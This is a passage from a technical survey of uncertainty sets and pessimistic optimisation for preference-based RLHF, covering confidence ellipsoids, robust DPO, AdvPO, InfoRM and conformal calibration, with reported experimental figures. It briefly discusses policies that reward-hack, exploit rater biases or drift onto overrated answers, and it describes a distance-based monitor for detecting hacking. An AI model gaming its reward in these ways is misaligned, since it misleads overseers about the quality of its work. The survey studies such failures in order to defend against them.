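$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\ \le\ f = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\omega^2 n}+\lambda B^2},$$

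where $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector, $\lambda$ is the small multiple of the identity, $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\omega$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the designer considers possible. Their pessimistic estimator scores a policy by its lowest return within this ellipsoid, after subtracting a baseline feature vector $v$:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\langle\hat\theta,\bar\phi(\pi)-v\rangle-f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi)-v)\big\rVert_2 .$$

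If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the chosen policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's penalty. The planner chooses the policy with the highest worst-case gain over the baseline, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least the best policy's. The chosen policy's true gain is at least its worst-case gain, and the best policy's worst-case gain is below its true gain by at most twice its penalty.

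The bound involves the penalty of only one policy. For the shortfall to vanish as data accumulate, the comparisons must cover the direction from the baseline to the best policy's average features, so that

$$\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi(\pi^*)-v)\big\rVert_2$$

stays bounded. The data need not cover every other policy. In the chain with B as the baseline, this condition is easily met if A is the best option. If C is best, the penalty is five times as large, and the planner may keep B and miss C.

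Choosing the policy with the highest nominal return requires stronger assumptions about the data. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which the nominal policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The nominal policy fails because it can pick a rarely compared option that happened to win. They also prove that, among problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic policy's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

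The bound gives the ellipsoid's orientation and how its size changes with more data. However, a designer can't calculate the radius from it because of the constant $C$.

### Likelihood-ratio sets and their ellipsoidal relaxation

A more direct way to define the set is to keep every reward function that explains the data nearly as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}=\{\,r:\ \ell(r)\ge\ell(\hat r)-\zeta\,\}.$$

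Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plan for the worst reward in this likelihood-ratio set. The set needs no feature list, so the candidates can be neural networks that score whole trajectories. Since comparisons measure only differences in reward, they subtract the average reward of a reference distribution from each policy's expected reward, preferably using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons. The max-min problem is computationally hard in general, and their practical version replaces the limit on the likelihood with a penalty.

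For linear rewards, one can enclose the likelihood-ratio set in an ellipsoid. Moving from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta$ lowers the log-likelihood by at least

$$\tfrac12\,\omega\,(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)(\theta-\hat\theta),$$

because the curvature is never less than $\omega\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ between the two points. Every member of the likelihood-ratio set therefore satisfies

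$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top\Big)(\theta-\hat\theta)\le \frac{2\zeta}{\omega}.$$

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues derive their ellipsoid this way. Their published proof drops the factor of ½, so the likelihood term in the squared radius should be twice as large as stated.

This relaxation makes the radius much larger when rewards can be large. If reward differences can reach $M$, then $\omega=1/(2+e^M+e^{-M})$, which shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows. The radius grows like $1/\sqrt\omega$ in the relaxation and like $1/\omega$ in the bound of Zhu and colleagues. The table shows how much each radius grows relative to a problem where all choices are close to even.

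| Largest reward difference allowed | Radius, likelihood-ratio relaxation | Radius, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| 5 | 6.1 times | 38 times |
| 10 | 74 times | 5,507 times |

*A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) explains that the problem arises with choices because the curvature of the likelihood varies when labels are yes-or-no. If people instead gave numerical ratings with Gaussian noise, the curvature would be the same everywhere, and an ellipsoid would be no looser in its dependence on the size of the rewards.

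For a single reward difference, it is easy to compare the three sets directly. The table uses $\zeta=1.92$, the large-sample value for 95% confidence.

| Data | Ellipsoid from the curvature at the estimate | Likelihood-ratio set | Ellipsoid from the smallest slope, $M=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B in 60 of 100 | 0.01 to 0.81 | 0.01 to 0.81 | −2.0 to 2.8 |
| C beats B in 3 of 4 | −1.2 to 3.4 | −1.0 to 4.1 | −10.9 to 13.1 |

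With 100 comparisons, the curvature ellipsoid and the likelihood-ratio set agree to two decimal places, and the enclosing ellipsoid is six times as wide. With four comparisons, the likelihood-ratio set is lopsided, and the enclosing ellipsoid is so wide that it rules out nothing within the limit of 5. If C won all four, the likelihood would keep rising as C's lead grew, so there would be no finite estimate and no curvature ellipsoid. The likelihood-ratio set would have no upper limit, but it would still restrict C's lead to at least 0.48, and a pessimistic planner needs only that lower limit.

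Replacing the ellipsoid doesn't stop the theoretical guarantees from weakening when rewards are large. Pace and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio set, and the factor $1/\omega$ reappears in their bound on how far the policy falls short. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that an ellipsoid based on the curvature also keeps the factor out of the set but not out of the performance bound. They prefer the simpler matrix $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ because they can update it and its inverse with little computation after each comparison, whereas the curvature changes with every new estimate.

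The curvature ellipsoid is the sensible default when there are a few features and plenty of comparisons. The likelihood-ratio set is safer when some options have only a handful of comparisons or one side always wins.

### Robust DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, add a reward uncertainty set to it. They begin with a comparison graph, whose nodes are the options and whose edges carry the number of times people compared each pair. The graph's Laplacian matrix $L$ turns these counts into a measure of distance between reward vectors:

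$$v^\top L\,v=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

If all choices are near even, $L$ is four times the curvature matrix $H$. The uncertainty in the reward difference between two options behaves like electrical resistance. It adds up along a chain of comparisons and falls when several parallel routes connect the options. If the graph has separate pieces, no comparison links the rewards in one piece to those in another. For a connected graph, Ahmed and colleagues prove that an ellipsoid based on $L$ contains the true centred reward with a chosen probability.

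They then convert the ellipsoid to intervals by giving option $a$ a margin proportional to $\sqrt{(L^\dagger)_{aa}}$, where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of the Laplacian. For the chain of A, B and C, the margins are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.34 to 0.67, which matches the centred intervals above. The resulting box contains the whole ellipsoid, so it is at least as likely to contain the true reward, but it discards the correlation between the errors of A and B.

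The conversion lets a designer adjust a trained model without retraining it. With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the robust policy is the ordinary policy with each option's probability multiplied by $e^{-\text{margin}/\tau}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. In the chain with $\tau=0.5$ and a radius of one, this reweighting roughly halves C's odds against B and leaves the odds between A and B almost unchanged.

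Ahmed and colleagues tested robust DPO and DPO in a gridworld with safe and risky actions and very uneven numbers of preference comparisons, and made the environment twice as random at test time. Robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke constraints 73% less often. Ahmed and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of the 7% gain in return is noise.

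Their language-model test doesn't use the comparison graph. It adjusts Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, using an ambiguity score based on how strongly the model itself favours the preferred answer. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer was 0.58 with and without the adjustment. The 95% interval was 0.48 to 0.67 for ordinary DPO and the weaker adjustment, and 0.48 to 0.68 for the stronger one. These intervals include 0.5, the accuracy of guessing, and their width corresponds to about 100 test comparisons. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers rose from 21.97 to 22.20 or 23.05, depending on the strength, but with accuracy unchanged, this means the model became more confident without choosing better. The test therefore provides no evidence for intervals built from a comparison graph.

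### Ellipsoids over learned features

Almost every answer from a large language model is new, so a graph of compared answers would consist of thousands of unconnected pairs. Shared features connect these pairs, as in the ellipsoid over last-layer weights that Zhang and colleagues use. Their method, AdvPO (adversarial policy optimisation), needs only one reward model, and computing an answer's uncertainty takes one multiplication by a precomputed matrix.

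The worst weights in an ellipsoid have a formula, so AdvPO can train the policy with an ordinary algorithm on an adjusted reward. Let $M$ be the matrix that defines the ellipsoid, $b$ its radius and $g$ the difference between the policy's average features and those of the reference answers. The adjusted reward for an answer with features $e$ is

$$\langle\hat\theta,e\rangle - b\,\frac{e^\top M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}} .$$

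The penalty on an answer depends on which direction the whole policy has moved. An answer loses reward if it pushes the policy further from the references in an uncertain direction, and gains reward if it pulls the policy back. Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is less conservative than penalising each answer for its own uncertainty.

They build $M$ by adding up the features of single answers, both chosen and rejected, but under the theory of comparisons it should be built from feature differences. This can make unsupported comparisons look reliable. Suppose people compare B only with A, and C only with a fourth option, D, each many times. These data contain no information about B relative to C, but a matrix built from single answers gives a small uncertainty for the difference between them. Such a clean separation is unlikely in a language model because answers share features,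 but the same error can occur along any feature that rarely differs between the two answers in a pair.

The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters. In a simulation where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the learned reward drifted from the true one. On a summarisation task, the disagreement among three smaller reward models did not track this drift reliably. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human judges compare the resulting models' answers. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for AdvPO.

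| Opponent | Assistant dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference answers subtracted | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, one penalty per answer | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three smaller models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

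The third row is the most relevant to shape because both methods use the same uncertainty estimates but differ in whether the adversary picks one set of weights for the whole policy or a separate set for each answer. AdvPO won clearly on summaries and more modestly on dialogue. But it also had reference answers, and the last row shows how much those matter.

The second row adds another complication, because part of the improvement may come from more stable training rather than from robustness. Subtracting the reward of fixed reference answers does not change which policy is best under a single reward, yet AdvPO's lead on summaries was 57 points over plain PPO and only 16 over PPO with references.

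### Distances in an information-bottleneck model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, change the features before measuring any distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short random code. The training objective favours codes that predict which answer people preferred and penalises any other information the codes carry about the text. This is meant to remove incidental features, such as length, that an ordinary reward model can treat as quality.

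They then penalise each answer for its Mahalanobis distance from the answers of the original model, the one that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. For an answer with code $s$, the distance is

$$\sqrt{(s-m)^\top S^{-1}(s-m)},$$

where $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original model's codes. This has the form of an ellipsoid's penalty for a single answer with $m$ as the baseline, and Miao and colleagues argue that it is equivalent to pessimistic planning. But $S$ describes how much the original model's answers vary, while $H$ describes what people compared. If the original model varies its tone a great deal and raters never compared tones, the Mahalanobis penalty treats tone as safe. More comparisons do not shrink this penalty either, so it is closer to a set tied to a reference policy than to a confidence set.

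Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows wins, ties and losses for InfoRM with the distance penalty, averaged over the four models.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM without a penalty | 29 / 48 / 23 | 40 / 42 / 19 |
| InfoRM with a KL penalty | 55 / 29 / 16 | 32 / 42 / 26 |

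The penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still showed some reward hacking. It was only slightly better than a KL penalty there, but the KL penalty restricted the model far more on helpfulness prompts.

A designer can also use the distance to watch for reward hacking during training. If the original model's codes are roughly Gaussian, the squared distance roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can track the share of answers that are improbably far away. This share rose sharply when reward hacking began. But outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably correspond to hacked answers, so the method depends on the compressed code. GPT-4 identified the hacked answers using a list of known symptoms, such as repetition and excessive caution, so it is unclear whether the distance would detect unfamiliar kinds of hacking.

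### When the comparisons mislead

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If either assumption fails, the ellipsoid can be small and still exclude the true reward.

When raters are biased, collecting more comparisons from them can make the uncertainty set less likely to contain the true reward. Suppose A and B are equally good, but raters like A's confident tone and favour it as if its reward were 0.3 higher. A 95% interval for the difference in reward contains the true value of zero 68% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 0.3% of the time with 1,000, because the interval narrows around 0.3. A conformal correction based on held-out comparisons from the same raters would not help, since those labels have the same bias.

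Even unbiased labels may carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Suppose ten raters each judge A against B ten times, and the errors of any two labels from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times what the formula gives, and the standard error is 0.33 instead of 0.20. Refitting the model on random samples of raters, each with all their labels, rather than on random samples of single comparisons, would reveal the larger error.

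Rankings cause a similar problem. Researchers often have a person rank $K$ answers and then treat the ranking as $K(K-1)/2$ separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate still converges to the right weights but is less precise than one fitted to the whole ranking. The curvature also overstates the estimate's precision. When the answers are equally good, the true variance is $(K+1)/3$ times the variance that the curvature implies, so with seven answers the standard errors should be 63% larger.

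The choice model can be wrong. If 10% of labels are accidentally reversed, a true difference of 0.3 is estimated as 0.24, and a true difference of 3 as 1.8. Large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones, so rescaling cannot correct the estimates. Disagreement between raters causes a different error. If half of them prefer A by 3 and the other half prefer B by 3, the fitted difference is zero with a standard error of about 0.2, which gives a narrow set around a reward that no rater holds.

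One way to detect a wrong model is to directly compare options that are linked only through other options. Suppose the true reward falls by 3 from A to B and by 3 again from B to C, and 10% of labels are reversed. A model that ignores the reversals would put A ahead of C by 3.7 based on comparisons of neighbouring options, but by 2.2 based on direct comparisons of A and C. The designer cannot make this check with the chain of 104 comparisons, because nobody compared A with C.

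Zhu and colleagues treat the learned features as fixed, so the ellipsoid leaves out uncertainty about the features themselves, a problem that comparison graphs don't have. They note that developers usually train the whole network on the preference data. Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem for infinitely wide networks, whose features barely change during training, and suggest that also using earlier layers might improve the estimates.

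The matrix can also become out of date when developers retrain the reward model. Suppose retraining doubles the length of every feature vector and halves the weights. Rewards stay the same, but a penalty calculated with the old matrix doubles. Developers should therefore recompute the features of every past comparison after each update. Recomputing does not help if the network gives a new kind of bad answer almost the same features as a familiar good one, which is again the problem of an incomplete feature list.

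## Calibrating the set with held-out preferences

An ellipsoid built from comparisons needs a radius, and the available formulas for it rely on large samples or unknown constants. Conformal prediction instead sizes a set by measuring a fitted model's errors on held-out data, so its guarantee holds for any sample size, even if the model is poor.

### Split conformal prediction

The usual version, split conformal prediction, randomly divides the data into a training part and a calibration part. The designer fits a model to the training part and chooses a score that measures how badly an outcome disagrees with the model, such as the size of the prediction error. The designer then calculates this score for each of the $n$ calibration cases. To keep the probability of missing a new outcome to at most $\delta$, the designer sets the threshold to the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$.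 The prediction set for a new case contains every outcome that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with 95% probability. A bad model produces high scores and therefore a large set, but the set still covers the outcome with 95% probability.

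Calibrating a reward set directly requires calibration cases with known true rewards, but raters reveal only which answer they prefer. *LatentCP*, the method in *Beyond Prediction* (2026), instead calibrates a prediction set for something observable, then keeps every value of the hidden quantity under which the observable outcome would usually fall in that set.

### From choice sets to reward sets

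*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It splits the labelled comparisons into a pilot part and a calibration part, and sets aside a third collection of prompts with candidate answers but no labels.

They first train a pilot policy on the pilot part with ordinary DPO. This policy implies a reward for every answer, $\tau\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy. The Bradley–Terry model turns these rewards into a probability for each possible choice in a comparison. Each calibration comparison's score is the negative logarithm of this probability for the rater's actual choice.

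The threshold then defines a choice set for each new pair of answers, and this set can contain one answer, both or neither. For example, if the threshold corresponds to a choice to which the pilot assigned a probability of 10%, the set contains both answers unless the pilot assigns one of them a probability above 90%.

The third step turns choice sets into reward sets. Let $\delta_c$ be the permitted miss rate for choices and $\delta_r$ the larger one for rewards. A reward gap between the two answers stays in the reward set if choices generated from it would fall in the choice set with probability at least $1-\delta_c/\delta_r$. With $\delta_r = 0.20$ and $\delta_c = 0.05$, that probability is 75%. If the choice set contains only the first answer, people must prefer this answer at least 75% of the time, so the gap must be at least

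$$\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.10 .$$

There is no upper limit. Liu, Xu and colleagues keep every gap if the choice set contains both answers and, as a precaution, if it contains neither.

The last step trains the final policy on the unlabelled pairs. For each pair, an adversary picks the gap in the reward set that makes the policy's implied preferences fit worst, and training maximises this worst-case fit. Let $z$ be the gap that the policy implies and $\sigma$ the logistic function. If the choice set contains only the first answer and $z$ is positive, the adversary lets the second answer win 25% of the time, and the objective is

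$$\ln\sigma(z) - 0.25\,z .$$

The objective's slope is $0.75-\sigma(z)$, so the best policy implies a preference of exactly 75%. Ordinary DPO on a single label would keep pushing towards 100%. If both answers are in the choice set, the best gap is zero.

The 75% is the preference rate that the policy's implied rewards predict, not how often the policy gives the answer. With $\tau = 0.5$, a gap of $\ln 3$ multiplies the reference policy's odds between the two answers by $3^{1/0.5} = 9$, and a gap of zero leaves them unchanged.

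Although the training objective concerns fit and not return, for a prompt with two answers it gives the same policy as maximising the worst-case gain over the reference, after a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, across the same reward set. The worst gap for a policy that moves towards the first answer is $\ln 3$, which again multiplies the odds by nine. If the gap is unbounded, any move away from the reference could cause an unbounded loss, so the planner copies the reference. LatentCP-DPO therefore behaves like a set tied to a reference policy, with a separate set for each prompt and no coupling between prompts.

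### What the coverage theorem promises

The proof uses Markov's inequality. If the choice model is right, choices miss their sets at most 5% of the time on average. The reward set excludes the true gap only for pairs whose own miss rate is above 25%. With an average of at most 5%, at most one pair in five can have a miss rate that high, so the reward set contains the true gap with probability at least 80%.

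When people don't choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the bound becomes

$$\Pr(\text{true gap outside the set}) \;\le\; \delta_r\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\delta_c}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average total variation distance between people's real choice probabilities and those the model gives for the true reward. For two answers, this is just the difference in the preference rate. Suppose raters accidentally reverse one label in ten, so that a true 75% preference shows up as 70%. If all pairs were like this, $\Delta$ would be 0.05 and the permitted miss rate would double from 20% to 40%. With the earlier bias of 0.3 towards a confident tone, raters would prefer one of two equally good answers 57% of the time, and if all pairs were like this, the permitted miss rate would rise to 50%.

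Actual coverage can be far above the bound. Liu, Xu and colleagues assigned known rewards to six answers for each of several thousand real prompts and simulated the rankings, aiming for 90% coverage of rankings and 70% of rewards. Ranking coverage was 90.2%, but reward coverage was 97.5%. When they swapped two neighbouring answers in 10% of rankings, these figures became 90.1% and 98.0%. The reward sets were thus much larger than necessary, and the extra size also compensated for mild errors in the choice model. The test didn't include a bias shared by all raters.

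The 80% is an average over comparisons, and the misses may be spread unevenly. If a fifth of the prompts are medical, the reward sets could miss on every medical prompt and on no others. The 80% also does not apply to a policy's return, which depends on many prompts at once. With ten prompts and independent misses, all ten reward sets contain the true gap only 11% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the uncertainty of a win probability and that of a policy's value as separate targets.

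A designer could lower $\delta_r$ to compensate. Setting $\delta_r = 0.0002$ is enough to cover the gaps on 1,000 prompts simultaneously with probability 80%. Keeping the one-to-four ratio between the two miss rates then requires $\delta_c = 0.00005$. With fewer than 19,999 calibration comparisons, the threshold is infinite and every choice set contains both answers.

### Caution that more data do not remove

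A choice set also has to allow for the randomness of a single choice, which remains even when the designer knows the reward exactly. In the three-option example, people choose A over B 52% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 62%. Suppose the pilot estimates these rates exactly and the three pairs are equally common. The least likely choice, C over A, makes up 13% of all choices, so a set that may miss only 5% has to include it and all the others, which are more likely. Every choice set therefore contains both options, and LatentCP-DPO copies the reference policy however many comparisons people make. An ellipsoid fitted to the same data would shrink around the true rewards, and the planner would learn to choose A.

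Liu, Xu and colleagues prove a lower bound that makes this cost explicit. They construct a problem in which, for some pilot samples, the trained policy falls short of the best KL-regularised policy by at least

$$c\left[\frac{d}{n} + \left(1-\frac{2\delta_c}{\delta_r}\right)^2\left(\delta_c+\frac1m\right)\right]$$

with probability at least 1/16. Here $n$ is the number of unlabelled prompts, $m$ is the number of calibration comparisons, $d$ measures the complexity of the policy class, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and on $\tau$. More unlabelled prompts remove the first term but not the second. Their upper bound has a term proportional to $d/n$ too, so the rate is right.

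A second construction shows where the bias comes from. With one prompt, two answers and the miss rates above, the trained gap can only be $-\ln 3$, 0 or $\ln 3$. If the true gap is 2, a preference of 88%, the policy never reaches it. Even unlimited labels don't help here if the designer keeps the same two miss rates.

The simulations agreed with the theory. In a pairwise problem with 48 prompts and known rewards, raising the number of unlabelled samples from 128 to about a million reduced the shortfall from 0.000566 to 0.0000273, just above the theoretical floor of 0.0000266. The remaining bias was small here, but the researchers had restricted the policy to a line that passes through the true optimum.

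Another simulation, with four ranked answers per prompt, compared LatentCP-DPO with a planner facing an adversary that could pick any distribution over rankings. LatentCP-DPO's shortfall was 95% smaller, but this is a weak baseline because an unconstrained adversary makes the planner copy the reference policy. When the researchers repeated the comparison on eight real prompts with assigned rewards, LatentCP-DPO predicted 81% of preferences correctly, while the policy trained against the unconstrained adversary predicted exactly 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

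### Results with language models

The main test used Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues kept six answers per prompt, which gives 720 possible rankings, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. They then recalibrated every trained policy on fresh data and measured how many rankings its prediction sets contained at 50 coverage levels between 75% and 95%. The table also includes two tests that used a half-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer2, a dataset of human pairwise preferences.

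| Test | Plain DPO | LatentCP-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nectar: average rankings per set, out of 720 | 383.1 | 372.5 |
| Nectar: accuracy on pairs | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| HelpSteer2: accuracy on pairs | 58.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2, 20% of training labels reversed: accuracy after eight epochs | 54.1% | about 57.4% |

The Nectar sets were 2.78% smaller than plain DPO's, and accuracy was practically the same. The sets still contained about half of all rankings. An adapted version of *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) also reached 66.5%, and its sets were about as large as plain DPO's. This method has no adversary and uses conformal estimates of each answer's reliability to weight the training loss.

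The settings make it unclear what produced even this small gain. On Nectar, the researchers used miss rates of 0.30 for rewards and 0.20 for rankings, so a reward stays in the reward set if it gives the ranking set a probability of at least one-third. If all six answers have equal rewards, all 720 rankings are equally likely, so equal rewards stay in the reward set whenever the ranking set contains at least 240 rankings. The exact objective is then highest for a policy that keeps the reference policy's proportions. At 80% coverage, the final policy's ranking sets averaged about 300 rankings, and the pilot's were larger. Exact pessimistic training would therefore give the policy no useful signal on a prompt with a ranking set of average size. The useful signal must come from prompts with smaller sets or from the approximate solver, which does not always find the worst reward.

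The test with reversed labels gives better evidence for the method. Between the fourth and eighth epochs, plain DPO fitted the noisy labels more closely while its accuracy on clean test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1%. LatentCP-DPO's accuracy barely changed over those epochs. A finite target for each preference apparently prevents the policy from memorising bad labels, whether or not it improves worst-case return. The only test of the trained policies' own answers used 128 prompts and an automatic reward model, and the two methods' average scores differed by less than 0.001.

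### Learning a set from decisions

People's decisions also reveal what they value. In *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, Lin, Delage and Chan (2024) calibrate a set from observed decisions, such as the routes drivers take. They assume that each person minimises a cost that is linear in unknown parameters, and that people perceive these parameters with error.

The method starts in the standard way, by splitting the data and using the training part to find one parameter vector, $\bar\theta$, that explains the decisions well. Calibration then measures, for each held-out decision, the angle $\bar\theta$ would have to turn before that decision became optimal. Only the direction of $\bar\theta$ matters, since doubling every cost leaves the best decision unchanged. The threshold is a conformal quantile of these angles, and the uncertainty set is the cone of all directions within the threshold angle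 of $\bar\theta$. The planner picks the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over the cone.

Here, 90% coverage means that, with probability at least 90%, the cone contains some parameter vector that would make the next person's decision optimal. That vector need not be the true one, or even the one the person had in mind. To bound the loss from the robust decision, Lin and colleagues also assume that the average perception is close to the truth and that coverage is complete.

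One of their examples shows why a single estimate can fail. The planner can choose a good option, one that costs 100 times as much, or anything in between. As data accumulate, a standard estimation method settles on a cost vector under which all of these tie, so the planner chooses among them at random and its average loss is 35. A robust planner using a cone with any angle below 90 degrees eventually finds the good option.

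The experiments simulated 1,000 people who misjudged each parameter by a factor of one-half to two, plus noise. In a route-finding problem with 120 parameters, robust decisions had 20–30% less excess cost than decisions based on a single estimate. In a problem of packing the most valuable items within a budget, they had 40–57% less. Measured by people's own perceptions, the reductions were 15–23% and 14–20%, respectively. With only 160 people, robust decisions had no benefit because there was too little data for either the estimate or the angle.

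A cone has the same width in every direction, so it can't record that the data determine some trade-offs better than others.

### Learning the shape for the decision

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) give a general reason to combine conformal sets with max-min planning in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. They study a decision maker who wants the highest payoff that can be guaranteed with a chosen probability, and prove that the max-min choice is optimal if this decision maker knows only the set's average coverage. They also prove that the best set depends on the payoffs, so a set designed only to predict well may be the wrong shape.

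Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, learn the set's shape from the decision problem. The set is a polyhedron around a prediction, and the method adjusts the angles and relative distances of its faces to reduce the robust planner's worst-case loss. At each step, a conformal threshold sets the polyhedron's size so that it still covers the required share of the data. In the three-option example, the corner where A and B are both overestimated by 0.6 rules out mixing them. A learned polyhedron would place a face across that corner, as close to the centre as the data allow, and extend further where only one reward is lower than estimated.

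After learning the shape, the method discards the threshold and calculates a new one from fresh data, because the learned faces fit the particular errors in the learning data and a threshold from those data tends to be too small. Chen and colleagues prove that the fresh threshold restores the full guarantee. In their experiments, the version without fresh data fell below its target with four uncertain outcomes, but the difference was negligible with two.

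In one test, the planner divided a fixed total between two options with uncertain costs. This is a one-state problem like the three-option example, with costs in place of rewards. Each of 20 runs used 300 cases to learn the set's shape and 300 to recalibrate it, with a coverage target of 90%.

| Set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 90.2% | 1.13 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
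| Ball | 90.2% | 1.05 | 0.178 | 0.034 |
| Polygon learned for small area | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
| Polygon learned for the decision | 89.8% | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.032 |

Shape mattered more than size, since the polygon learned for the decision had by far the lowest worst-case cost of the four despite being larger than the one learned for small area. But the plain box had half as much regret on the test data, so a better guarantee did not mean better decisions on average. On real data on buildings' heating and cooling needs, the learned polygon again had the lowest worst-case cost of the methods with a coverage guarantee.

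Neither Lin and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues has tried their method on an MDP with random transitions. Route-finding is a deterministic special case of an MDP, and planning with a known model is a linear program in the occupancy measure, so the cone could in principle be calibrated on experts' visit frequencies. The learned polyhedron faces a more basic obstacle because it needs calibration cases with observed outcomes, which here would be true rewards.

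### When the policy leaves the calibration data

All these guarantees concern new cases that resemble the calibration cases, and optimisation changes the cases. Suppose a reward model's sets miss 5% of the reference policy's answers. These misses include a rare kind of answer, 1% of the total, which the model always overrates and the sets always miss. A policy trained on the model's rewards may give this kind of answer half the time, which would make its miss rate at least 50%. Exchangeability fails because the model's errors affect which answers the policy learns to give. LatentCP-DPO's bound on the policy's shortfall accounts for this only through a factor that grows when the compared answers provide little information about the answers that the policies give.

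Using the calibration data to choose among policies causes a second problem. Suppose the designer will accept harmful answers at most 10% of the time, and ten candidate policies each have a true rate of 12%. If the designer tests each one on its own 100 cases and accepts any with ten or fewer harmful answers, there is a 98% chance that at least one passes.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, deal with both problems by calibrating the policy instead of a set. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and an optimised policy $\pi_1$ that nobody has tested. The deployed policy is a compromise,

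$$\pi_c(a\mid x)\ \propto\ \min\big\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ c\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big\},$$

where $x$ is the prompt or situation and $c$ is a cap. A very low cap gives the safe policy, and a very high one gives the optimised policy. If the safe policy plays A, B and C equally often and the optimised one plays them 59%, 36% and 5% of the time, a cap of 1 gives 46.5% for A and for B, and 7% for C. Quantilizers limit the same ratio, but there the designer has to supply a bound on hidden costs, whereas here data determine the cap.

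The designer knows exactly how each candidate would distribute its actions, and so can reweight past cases to estimate the candidate's average loss. The calculation adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss to allow for the next case. The method starts at the lowest cap, raises it step by step, and stops at the first value where the estimate exceeds the limit, even if some higher cap would appear to pass.

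For losses between 0 and $B$ and a limit $\alpha$, the deployed policy's expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case is replaced by another. With a limit of 10%, losses of 0 or 1 and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound is 11.8%. Unlike LatentCP-DPO's coverage, this is a statement about the average loss of the policy that the designer deploys. It is still an average over situations and calibration samples, and it assumes that the situations themselves don't change. The exact weights are also too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

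In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a simulated version of molecular design. Without control, the share of infeasible proposals rose above 80%. The method kept the share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% led to slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In a second experiment, a learner chose which data points to label under a limit of 20% on rule violations. It stayed within the limit on all three datasets while its prediction error fell.

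The method needs an observable loss, such as whether a sequence is feasible. Preference data could supply one if raters compared each answer with a fresh answer from the safe policy, and the loss recorded whether they preferred the safe policy's answer. The safe policy would lose half of these comparisons against itself on average, so limiting the loss rate to slightly above 50% would guard against a policy that raters like less, but not against one that exploits their biases.

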